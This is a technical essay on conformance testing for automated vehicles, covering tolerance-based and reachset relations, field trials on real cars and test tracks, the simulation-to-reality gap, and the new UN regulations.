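The adapter has to turn the car's signals into the model's actions before the tester can compare the two. Suppose it reports "brake" whenever deceleration rises above 2 m/s². A car that slows at 1.5 m/s² for a distant obstacle then fails, because the tester never receives a "brake". A car that brakes at about 2 m/s² may produce several "brake" actions, because sensor noise pushes the reading back and forth across the threshold. A second threshold prevents these repeats by letting the adapter report a new "brake" only after deceleration has fallen below, say, 1 m/s².

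The adapter should report a "turn" when the car's position enters a new street, because every move in the control model of Marsso and colleagues takes the car into another street. The steering angle is an unsuitable signal because it also changes when a car passes a parked van.

In the other direction, the adapter has to add details that the model lacks. An "obstacle" in the control model blocks a whole street, but a simulator needs an object with a size and an exact position. If the adapter places the object on the sidewalk, a correct controller drives past and fails the test.

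Even a simple data transfer can introduce an error that, if unnoticed, would look like a fault in the system under test. In *A Tool Prototype for Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers connected a test program in Matlab to a separate simulator, and the two programs exchanged the simulator's state at every time step. Existing software did not unpack this data correctly, so the researchers wrote their own.

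### One late braking manoeuvre, compared three ways

Suppose a model predicts that a car travelling at 15 m/s starts to brake at time zero, at 5 m/s². The real car brakes equally hard but starts 80 ms late. From then on, it is 0.4 m/s faster than predicted until the predicted car stops. The real car stops after 23.7 metres instead of 22.5. Whether this counts as a fault depends on how the tester compares the car's behaviour with the model's prediction.

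With exact matching, the adapter rounds the signals to actions before the tester applies a relation such as ioco, so the verdict depends on how coarsely the adapter rounds. If the only action is "brake" and the model has no time limits, the late car passes. If the adapter instead reports the speed to the nearest metre per second at fixed moments, the car will probably fail, because a gap of 0.4 m/s changes the rounded value about 40% of the time.

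Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare the signals themselves and allow a time tolerance τ and a value tolerance ε. Let the car have the value *y*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ and the model the value *y*′ₖ at time *s*ₖ. The two runs are close if

for every *i* there is a *k* with |*t*ᵢ − *s*ₖ| < τ and ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*′ₖ‖ < ε, and for every *k* there is such an *i*.

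The car's readings must be checked against the model's, and the model's against the car's. If the model's brake lights flash for 50 ms and the car's never do, every "off" reading from the car has a matching "off" reading from the model close to it in time. The missing flash shows up only when the model's "on" readings are checked for a match. The full definition also requires both systems to have switched modes, for example by changing gear, the same number of times by the matching moments. Aerts and colleagues drop this condition for simplicity.

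In the braking example, a time tolerance of just over 80 ms makes the speeds agree fully, while one of 50 ms covers 0.25 m/s of the difference and leaves 0.15 m/s. No time shift makes the positions agree, because the predicted car never gets beyond 22.5 metres. The value tolerance for position would have to exceed 1.2 metres to cover the gap. A tester who compares only speeds would therefore approve a car that hits a wall 23 metres ahead.

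Reachset conformance uses a model that allows a range of behaviour. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, define it by the states each system can reach at each time *t* under the same input *u*:

Reachₜ(car, *u*) ⊆ Reachₜ(model, *u*) for all *u* and all *t* ≥ 0.

Suppose the model allows braking to start at any point in the first 100 ms. After one second, the modelled car is travelling at between 10 and 10.5 m/s and has covered between 12.5 and 12.98 metres. The late car is travelling at 10.4 m/s and has covered 12.88 metres. The model can reach that combination of speed and distance, so the late car passes.

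The tester has to check the combination of speed and distance as well as each range separately. A car at 10.5 m/s after only 12.5 metres would lie within both ranges, but no run of the model produces that pair of values. An earlier method enclosed the reachable states in a box, so it would have accepted the pair. Roehm and colleagues replaced the box with tighter shapes and could then prove non-conformance for more versions of a simplified car model.

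Conformance tests also allow for measurement error. If the speed sensor may be off by 0.05 m/s, a reading of 10.53 m/s after one second is not a failure, because the true speed may be 10.48 m/s, which the model allows. A reading of 10.56 m/s is a failure because even the lowest possible true speed, 10.51 m/s, is outside the model's range. Tools usually compute a set of allowed values slightly larger than the true one, so the test can miss small violations, but any violation it reports is real as long as the error bound is correct.

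### Which safety properties carry over

Engineers often prove something about the model and want it to hold for the car. How much carries over depends on the relation.

| Relation | What carries over to the car | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | rules about the order of actions, for inputs the model covers | "brake" follows "obstacle" |
| Closeness in time and value | a weaker version of each rule, for the signals compared | "at most 10 m/s from 1 second on" becomes "at most 10 + ε from 1 + τ on" |
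| Reachset conformance | rules that the car is never in a given state at a given time | the car never gets beyond 24 metres |

With closeness, engineers have to prove a stricter rule for the model than they need for the car. To guarantee that the car keeps a gap of 2 metres with a value tolerance of half a metre, they must prove that the model keeps a gap of 2.5 metres, and the gap must be one of the signals they compare. Closeness also allows the car's events to happen in a different order from the model's. If the model steers briefly left and then right within 100 ms, a car that steers right and then left may still be close to it. A stricter relation, named after the mathematician Skorokhod, allows time shifts only if they preserve the order of events.

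Reachset conformance does not require the car's successive states to belong to a single run of the model. Suppose that in the model each car keeps a constant distance of up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane. A real car that weaves half a metre to either side is always in a state the model can reach, so it conforms. A proof that the model's cars never go more than 1 metre off centre therefore also holds for the real car, but a proof that they never weave does not. This example is adapted from Roehm and colleagues, who consider the loss acceptable when the aim is to prove that a car avoids collisions. ModelPlex, by contrast, checks each step from one state to the next.

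All these guarantees require the relation to hold for every input, and a test checks only some inputs. A car that comes up behind a cyclist may correctly slow down or change lanes, so a test that requires closeness to a single predicted run would fail one of two good decisions. A tester could instead combine several relations, using exact matching to check the decision, then comparing the motion with the model's prediction for that decision, and using reachable sets to rule out collisions.

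### Conformance tests on two vehicles

The most detailed trials of these ideas on cars come from UnCoVerCPS, a European research project. Its *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) compares simple models of vehicle motion with two cars, one from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and one from Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre.

The DLR car was a 2009 Volkswagen Passat with satellite positioning and motion sensors. Its controller followed a prescribed path at 10 m/s. The four manoeuvres were a lane change, a swerve out of the lane and straight back, a double lane change with a pause between the two moves, and a slalom. The car drove each manoeuvre ten times, five with a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and five with up to 4 m/s², which gave 40 recordings.

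The researchers built the tolerance into the model by adding unknown disturbances and measurement errors, each with an upper limit. For each recording, a program then looked for disturbances and errors within these limits that would make the model reproduce the recording exactly. In one version, the model received the steering and acceleration that the car had measured. In the other, it received the values that the controller had requested and included a model of how the steering and drive respond.

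The conformance test for Tecnalia's Renault Twizy, a small electric vehicle, used reference data from a detailed simulator for a lane change and a double lane change. The researchers had fitted the simple model's parameters to real drives, but the test compared that model with the simulator.

| Largest error allowed | Passat, measured inputs | Passat, requested inputs | Twizy, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
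| Position, in each direction | 4 cm | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| Speed | 0.05 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Rate of turning | 2° per second | 2° per second | 0.4° per second |
| Disturbance along the road | 0.98 m/s² | 0.20 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² |
| Measured acceleration | not used | 2 m/s² | not given |
| Requested acceleration, disturbance | not used | 0.5 m/s² | 0.07 m/s² |
| Requested steering angle, disturbance | not used | 1° | 0.8° |

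Within these limits, the models accounted for all 40 Passat recordings and both Twizy manoeuvres. The Twizy's smaller errors are weak evidence about real roads because its tests were simulated, and a simulator has no faulty sensors or worn brakes unless someone adds them.

The limits for the Passat were too loose to prove anything about safety. When Hartung and colleagues tried to compute every state the model could reach, the sets kept growing. If a model assumes the worst combination of sensor and actuator errors at every moment, the modelled car may go out of control even if the real one never does. They then tried reachset conformance, which needs less uncertainty, but found conforming models for only two manoeuvres, the lane change and the double lane change at 2 m/s². The reachable sets for these were still noticeably too large.

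Rausch and Oehlerking improved on this with a method that starts with no uncertainty in the model's equations. Whenever a measured point falls outside the reachable set, the method adds a little uncertainty in the direction of the miss and repeats the test. It produced a single model that conformed to all four manoeuvres at 2 m/s², a total of about 3 kilometres of driving. The model's reachable positions spanned at most 31 centimetres sideways and 40 centimetres along the road, which Rausch and Oehlerking considered precise enough for verification. If the sideways uncertainty exceeded half a metre, a verifier might have to assume that the car was already in the next lane.

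But a model will always fit data that engineers have widened it to fit. Building the model from three manoeuvres and checking it against the fourth was more informative. The model passed when the fourth was the lane change or the double lane change, and failed when it was the swerve or the slalom. A model based on gentle driving therefore doesn't cover abrupt driving, which is when a collision is most likely.

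The researchers also looked for failures by comparing the simple model with a detailed simulation. For each of three manoeuvres, they ran 500 random tests and 500 chosen by an optimiser. None broke conformance, although the optimiser found cases closer to the limit. Among the extreme settings the researchers had used to build the model, the lane change with the smallest margin was the one that took 12 seconds, although intuition would suggest the one that took 4.

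These tests concern how a car follows a given path. They do not show whether a controller chose the right path.

### Choosing the tolerance

In UnCoVerCPS, a mismatch counted against the model, so the researchers adjusted the model. Engineers who are judging a controller have to set the tolerance before testing, or they could excuse any fault by widening the tolerance afterwards. Aerts and colleagues let the user choose the tolerance because it depends on the application.

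For a car, the spare distance is a sensible starting point for setting tolerances. If the model's car always stops 2.5 metres before an obstacle, the real car can start braking up to 167 ms late at 15 m/s, but only 83 ms late at 30 m/s. A single time tolerance for all speeds would therefore be too strict in town or too lenient on the motorway. Abbas and colleagues also fix a time tolerance and search for the smallest value tolerance at which two systems agree. Reporting this number with the verdict would let engineers see whether a new version of the software has moved closer to the limit.

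Tolerances cause problems where a small difference changes the right decision. Aerts and colleagues therefore keep their test inputs away from the boundaries between a model's modes, since a tolerated deviation could put the model and the system in different modes. For cars, this conflicts with the work of Li and colleagues, who placed their hardest tests close to the boundary between waiting and going. Near that boundary, the model should allow both decisions, and the tester should check only that the car's decision is safe.

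### Finding the cause of a failed test

A failed conformance test shows only that the recorded behaviour and the model disagree. The error may be in the controller, the model, the adapter or the assumptions about the environment.

Suppose the model requires a "brake" within 200 ms of an obstacle report, and the tester records one after 230 ms. The log shows that the controller sent its braking command after 150 ms and the deceleration crossed the adapter's threshold 80 ms later. If the limit applies to the controller, the controller was on time and the adapter used the wrong signal. If the limit applies to the whole car, the car is too slow, although the software may be correct.

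Engineers can look for the cause in this order:

1. Recompute the actions from the raw signals, preferably with a separately written program, and allow for delays on the link. Check also that each input reached the car in the form the model intended. If the corrected actions conform, the adapter caused the failure.
2. Compare the run with the assumptions about the environment, such as a dry road or a maximum walking speed. If the run broke one of them, the verdict doesn't count against the controller, but the model may need to cover that case.
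3. Give the vehicle model the measured steering and acceleration instead of the requested values. If the mismatch disappears, the likely cause is the way the car carried out the commands, or the model of that step.
4. Send the recorded inputs to the controller alone. If it produces a different output, the cause may be timing or something the controller remembered from earlier in the run.
5. Compare the controller's output with the written requirement. If the requirement forbids it, the controller is at fault. If the requirement allows it, the model is too strict. If the requirement is unclear, the people responsible for it have to decide.

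The substitution in step 3 comes from Hartung and colleagues, who used it to separate actuator errors from errors in the vehicle model. In one run, assuming the car steered exactly as requested gave errors of more than 2 degrees. Modelling the steering delay reduced them to about half a degree. They warn that a test that uses only measured values can miss errors between the controller and the car's motion, so it cannot replace the full test.

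After changing the model or the adapter, engineers should repeat the tests on some deliberately faulty controllers, because a change that allows a correct controller to pass may also allow a faulty one to pass.

### Why online tests are harder to replay

In step 4, the inputs recorded from an online test are valid only until the controller's output first differs from the recording, because the tester chose those inputs in response to the original outputs.

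The problem is worse when engineers want to check a repair. If the repaired car brakes 80 ms earlier at 15 m/s, it stops 1.2 metres shorter. A pedestrian who steps out at the recorded time may no longer be in its way, so the test can pass without testing the repair. Restarting the online tester with the same random seed doesn't solve this, because the tester's choices also change once the car reacts differently. It is better to turn the log into a conditional scenario, in which the pedestrian steps out when the car is at the recorded distance. The log should include the tester's random choices and its list of possible model states at each step.

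A time tolerance also delays the verdict. If a matching value may come up to 100 ms later, an online tester has to wait that long before it can declare a mismatch, and by then it may already have sent another input. Aerts and colleagues generated their tests in advance and described online generation as a non-trivial extension, of particular interest when the model allows several behaviours. Reachset conformance is easier to check online because the tester needs only the reachable set for the current moment, though it still has to compute that set in time. Partly for this reason, Rausch and Oehlerking simplified their vehicle model, which made the computation up to 1,500 times faster.

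### Controllers that have no design model

A neural network trained on driving data has no design model to conform to, because nobody writes down beforehand when it should brake. A list of requirements can only partly replace that model. Abbas and colleagues point out that requirements leave much of a complex system's behaviour unspecified, and that similarity to a trusted model gives engineers some confidence in the unspecified behaviour too.

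One substitute for the model is the previous version of the network. The closeness test works for any two systems that receive the same inputs, so engineers can use it to find where a new version drives differently. But a mismatch may be an improvement, because the old version may have been wrong.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing the whole system against explicit rules about a structured world model, which is a machine-readable description of the objects in a scene, their properties and their relations. One rule might be that if a pedestrian is on a crossing, an approaching car stops before it. The tester checks the rule against the sequence of scenes and the car's actions, without needing to know how the network reached its decision.

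The same description would help testers design tests and measure coverage. A tester could add a cyclist or move a pedestrian behind a van, instead of changing pixels at random, and record which combinations of objects and events the tests have included. Language models could draft rules from traffic law and accident reports, but Zheng and colleagues insist that independent tools must check the drafts. They cite TARGET, which translates traffic regulations into a small formal language and checks the result before it generates scenarios. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how many faults this kind of testing would find.

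The main objection is that the test depends on perception for its facts. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, the rule about the crossing does not apply, and a car that drives straight through passes the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning may be correct for a world model that is wrong, and they propose that each fact carry information about its source and uncertainty. This would help with a doubtful detection, but not with a pedestrian the system never detected.

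In a simulator, the tester can take the facts from the simulator's record. Checking each rule with the true objects and again with the perceived ones would also help locate the fault.

| With the true objects | With the perceived objects | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rule broken | rule kept | perception missed or misplaced something |
| rule broken | rule broken | the controller made a bad decision about what it had perceived |
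| rule kept | rule broken | the controller ignored an object that wasn't really there |

An end-to-end network does not output a list of the objects it perceives. A separate perception program could produce one from the same camera images, but the network may have based its decision on something else. The tester can still establish that the car broke a rule, but not whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and drove on. Public roads also provide no record of which objects were actually present, so the test leaves out any pedestrian the perception program misses.

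## Whether a verdict from a simulator holds for a real car

As real components replace simulated ones, a tester loses advantages of simulation such as an exact record of events. The UnCoVerCPS drives showed how closely the motion of a real car following a set path can match a model. But the verdict on a controller also depends on what the sensors detect and how the software reacts.

### From software to the public road

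Between a simulator and a public road there are several intermediate set-ups.

| Set-up | What is real | What the tester controls | What the tester can observe | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a simulator | the driving software | all surroundings, and the passing of time | the exact state of every object | reload the scene |
| Hardware in the loop | the software and its computer, sometimes sensors | all simulated surroundings | exact simulated state, real response times | reload the scene, restart the hardware |
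| Vehicle in the loop | a car on an empty track | simulated traffic and sensor data | virtual objects exactly, the car as well as its positioning allows | drive the car back |
| Augmented reality | the car, its sensors and the track | virtual road users | as above, plus real sensor data | drive the car back |
| Test track | everything, with dummies for people | dummies and other vehicles, within the limits of the equipment | whatever the instruments measure | reposition the car and the dummies |
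| Public road | everything | little beyond the car's route | whatever the sensors pick up | impossible |

The tester can easily pause the world to compute the next input only in the first set-up. Once a real car is moving, an online tester has to compute each input by its deadline.

Time with real equipment is scarce, so engineers have to choose which tests to run on it. For their freight train, Eder and colleagues suggest that once module tests have shown that the software matches its model, tests on the real train should exercise every normal transition of that model. Exceptional transitions, such as those caused by a wrong position reading, can mostly be left to the module tests. A coordinating program would track which transitions still need testing and assign them to the real train or to simulators. This rule doesn't help with an end-to-end neural network, which has no such model.

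### Sending inputs to a moving car

The input "obstacle" takes one command in a simulator, but with real equipment someone has to put an object in the way and later remove it. To test how a controller handles a bad position reading, someone has to corrupt the reading before it reaches the software. Eder and colleagues call such tests intrusive, and suggest moving remotely controlled vehicles onto the track and off again.

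Real objects also take time to move. If a dummy needs two seconds to reach the lane of a car travelling at 8 metres per second, the car covers 16 metres in that time. The tester has to choose the input at least that far ahead and predict what the car will do in the meantime. The tester also can't follow an "obstacle" immediately with a "clear", because the dummy needs time to leave. The environment model should therefore include the dummy's speed and a minimum time between inputs. The tester should use the same limits in the simulator, or the two sets of tests will not be comparable.

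In a simulator, an input that no controller could handle only wastes a run, but on a track it can wreck a car or injure someone. A separate program could check each input before the equipment carries it out. A car at 10 metres per second that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop, so the program would block any hard obstacle from entering the lane closer than that. Testing shorter distances would take a soft dummy or a virtual pedestrian.

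A safety driver adds protection but can cut a test short. If the driver brakes, nobody learns whether the controller would have braked a moment later. Engineers should decide before the test whether such a run counts as a fail or as inconclusive.

### Seven simulated tests repeated on a track

The most direct comparison of simulated and real verdicts dates from 2020. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the LGSVL simulator. They then tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 at the real site.

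In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied three values: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they stop (1 to 3 seconds). The safety rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart at all times. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

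The researchers simulated 1,294 tests, and about 2% broke the rule. They chose seven for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but had settings close to those of failed tests, and two that had passed and had settings close only to those of other passing tests. They left out a second group of failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

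A motor pulled the dummy along on a platform. The researchers wanted the dummy to start when the car reached a certain distance, but the equipment did not support this, and starting it by hand at an estimated distance was too inaccurate. Instead, a countdown began when the car moved off, and a person started the dummy when the countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

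| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
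| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of scenarios that failed in simulation were also unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. Of the 15 track runs of scenarios that passed in simulation, 14 were also safe. The exception was a near miss, at 1.94 metres instead of the simulated 5.85 metres.

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since a random choice would have included few failures. It is harder to say how far its verdicts can be trusted. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% for the first rate and 68% to almost 100% for the second. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were repeats of only seven tests.

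Whether the simulated and real verdicts agree also depends on the rule. They matched in 19 of 23 runs when the rule required 2.5 metres, but would have matched in only 14 if it had required 5 metres. A conformance test that compares exact distances or times would therefore need a more accurate simulator than a test that only checks for collisions.

Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, measured when and how the dummy moved, and simulated each run five more times with those values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in position or time. If two paths are identical except that one is a second late, the distance between them is 1. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4.

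If the car's position can be off by 5 metres, the simulated car has to keep a distance of more than 7.5 metres to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track. It did not keep that distance in any of the seven tests.

Some differences had identifiable causes. Apollo would not drive from the real starting position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Other possible causes were the simulated sensor data and the different computers running Apollo.

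The researchers replayed the recordings to find out why the car had behaved unsafely in six runs. They attributed four to Apollo's planning, which kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

### A real car among virtual road users

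Virtual road users avoid many of the problems with dummies. *Carrying out the second evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment* (Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues) reports on tests for PRISSMA, a French research project on the safety of autonomous vehicles. In February 2024, the research institute Inria drove an automated Renault Zoé at Transpolis, a test site built like a town. As the car drove, a program added virtual cars and pedestrians to the data from its laser scanners. The program also calculated which objects would hide others, including when one was real and the other virtual.

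The Zoé could therefore collide without damage. The team spent three days on calibration and adjustments, then made 124 recordings in two days.

| Situation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| A faster car comes up from behind | 10 of 20 |
| An oncoming car overtakes in the Zoé's lane | 6 of 20 |
| A car from the right fails to give way | 0 of 20 |
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view | about 25% |
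| A pedestrian steps out from behind a bus | about 25% |
| The same, with a real dummy as the pedestrian | 48% |

These situations came from an earlier French study of dangerous encounters between road users. Inria researchers had already generated thousands of CARLA scenarios from a formal model, but the track tests did not use them.

The last two rows come closest to comparing virtual pedestrians with physical dummies. Piperno and colleagues considered the car's behaviour similar in both cases. With 21 runs of each, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The timing also differed, because a laser sensor started the dummy so that it would hit the middle of the bumper if the car didn't stop. The results therefore don't show whether virtual pedestrians give the same verdicts as dummies.

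More worryingly, the log of individual runs shows that a car coming up from behind hit the Zoé in all ten runs on 15 February, but on 16 February the Zoé steered left and escaped in all ten. The team used the same settings on both days. If the chance of a collision had also stayed the same, a split this clean would occur about once in 90,000 times. The researchers suspect that the Zoé estimated the other car's speed less accurately in the runs with collisions, but this doesn't explain why it did so only on the first day. If the team had tested on only one day, it would have reported either that the car always failed or that it never did.

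Augmented reality also introduces errors. Virtual objects are placed using the real car's estimated position, so an error in that estimate can put a virtual pedestrian in the wrong spot. The team also judged collisions by watching an on-board display, which could lag behind events. A tester could instead calculate collisions from the recorded positions, but would still need to allow for the positioning error.

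The European project AITHENA is at an earlier stage. *Report on physical set-up, digital twin and hybrid testing approaches* (Gkentsidis, Munté and colleagues, 2025) describes a real car that drives on an empty track in Spain while CARLA simulates the traffic. The driving function receives either the exact positions of the virtual objects or data from virtual sensors. As a first check, the team used a single real car to reproduce a field test in which a car adjusted its speed to the vehicle ahead.

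The aim was to check that real positions mapped correctly onto the simulated world, and the report gives no rate of agreement between verdicts. All the tests so far ran on the car's own computer. The team expects that complex scenes may need an external computer, but it has not yet measured how much delay a wireless link would add. In online testing, that delay would affect both the driving commands and the tester's next input. The team also wants more realistic virtual scenes.

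### How the simulator misleads

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four set-ups using the same courses and driving systems. The vehicle was a Donkey Car, a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, and it drove indoors. The two driving systems were an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with the depth sensor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

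| Driving system and course | Fully real | Simulator only | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
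| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced both false failures and false passes. At the bend, it failed an end-to-end network that drove well in reality and passed a modular system that failed half its real runs. In the unfamiliar room, it passed a network that failed every real run.

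The simulated car's motion was inaccurate too. Its turning radius was 45% too small in left turns, and it travelled 30% too far at a given throttle. Using the real car almost eliminated these errors, but the network still failed all five runs at the bend when its camera images were simulated. With real images and virtual obstacles, it passed every run. So in these tests, the simulated sensor data distorted the verdicts more than the simulated motion did.

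Lambertenghi and colleagues confirmed this for the modular system by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs at the bend, both in reality and in simulation. This suggests a simulator may be more reliable for testing a planner on its own than for testing a whole car. Testers can also use true positions to help find the cause when simulated and real verdicts disagree.

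With the depth sensor, the error in placing a single virtual obstacle grew from 3 centimetres at a distance of 40 centimetres to 12 centimetres at 160. The agreement in the last column is still impressive, but it comes from three courses and a few runs of each. A model car also lacks the weight and suspension of a full-sized one, and a better simulator might have produced smaller differences. Both driving systems ran on the same workstation in every set-up, so the study did not measure the effect of moving the software to a car's own computer.

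### What UN rules require

Regulators now also have to judge simulation results. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. One, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, provides common requirements for countries that certify vehicles in other ways.

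Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out credible tests and provide structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have audited safety processes and monitor their vehicles in service. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists simulation, track tests and real-world trials among the test methods. A manufacturer therefore can't replace all real driving with simulation.

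According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft rules rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe) than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A verdict from a simulator would be one piece of evidence in that argument.

An amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, proposed on 10 June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It also clarifies which provisions apply to confirmatory track tests. For the simulator at GoMentum, this documentation might state that the simulated car turned too sharply and that the tests covered one pedestrian at one junction.

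It is harder to say how close a simulator has to be to reality. In May 2026, experts met to discuss extending virtual tests to other UN vehicle rules, and most wanted to start from the text on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points they still had to agree on.

### The same tests in simulation and on a track

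Nobody appears to have run the same online tester with the same formal model both in simulation and on a track. The main difficulty is that the tester's inputs change when the car reacts differently.

Engineers could first run the online tester in simulation and turn each log into a conditional scenario. They could then run the same scenario in the simulator and on the real car and compare the verdicts.

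A reasonable start would be 100 tests at one junction: 20 that failed in simulation, 20 that narrowly passed and 60 that passed comfortably. The comfortable passes are needed to estimate how often the simulator misses a failure. If all 60 also passed on the track, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar tests would fail there. Each test should run on two days, given what happened to the Zoé. At GoMentum's pace, the 200 track runs would take about four days, plus setup time. Each simulated test should also run several times, since a simulator can give different results for the same test.

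After the track runs, the engineers should simulate each test again with the timing that the pedestrian dummy actually achieved. If the simulator and track verdicts then agree, the track equipment probably caused the mismatch. The engineers could repeat any remaining mismatches using the real car with virtual pedestrians, and then with fully simulated sensor data, to find out whether the sensors or the car's motion caused them. Testing a few controllers with deliberate faults, such as late braking, would show whether each fault leads to the same verdict in simulation and on the track.

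The online tester should also get some time to choose its own inputs on the track. These runs could not be matched one by one with simulated runs, but they might reveal failures the tester never reached in the simulator.

If the car also passes on the track in nearly all the tests it passed comfortably in the simulator, engineers can rely on such passes for that car and type of junction, and use their track time for the close cases. If it fails many of them, the simulator can still help engineers choose track tests, but a simulated pass should not count as evidence that the car is safe.
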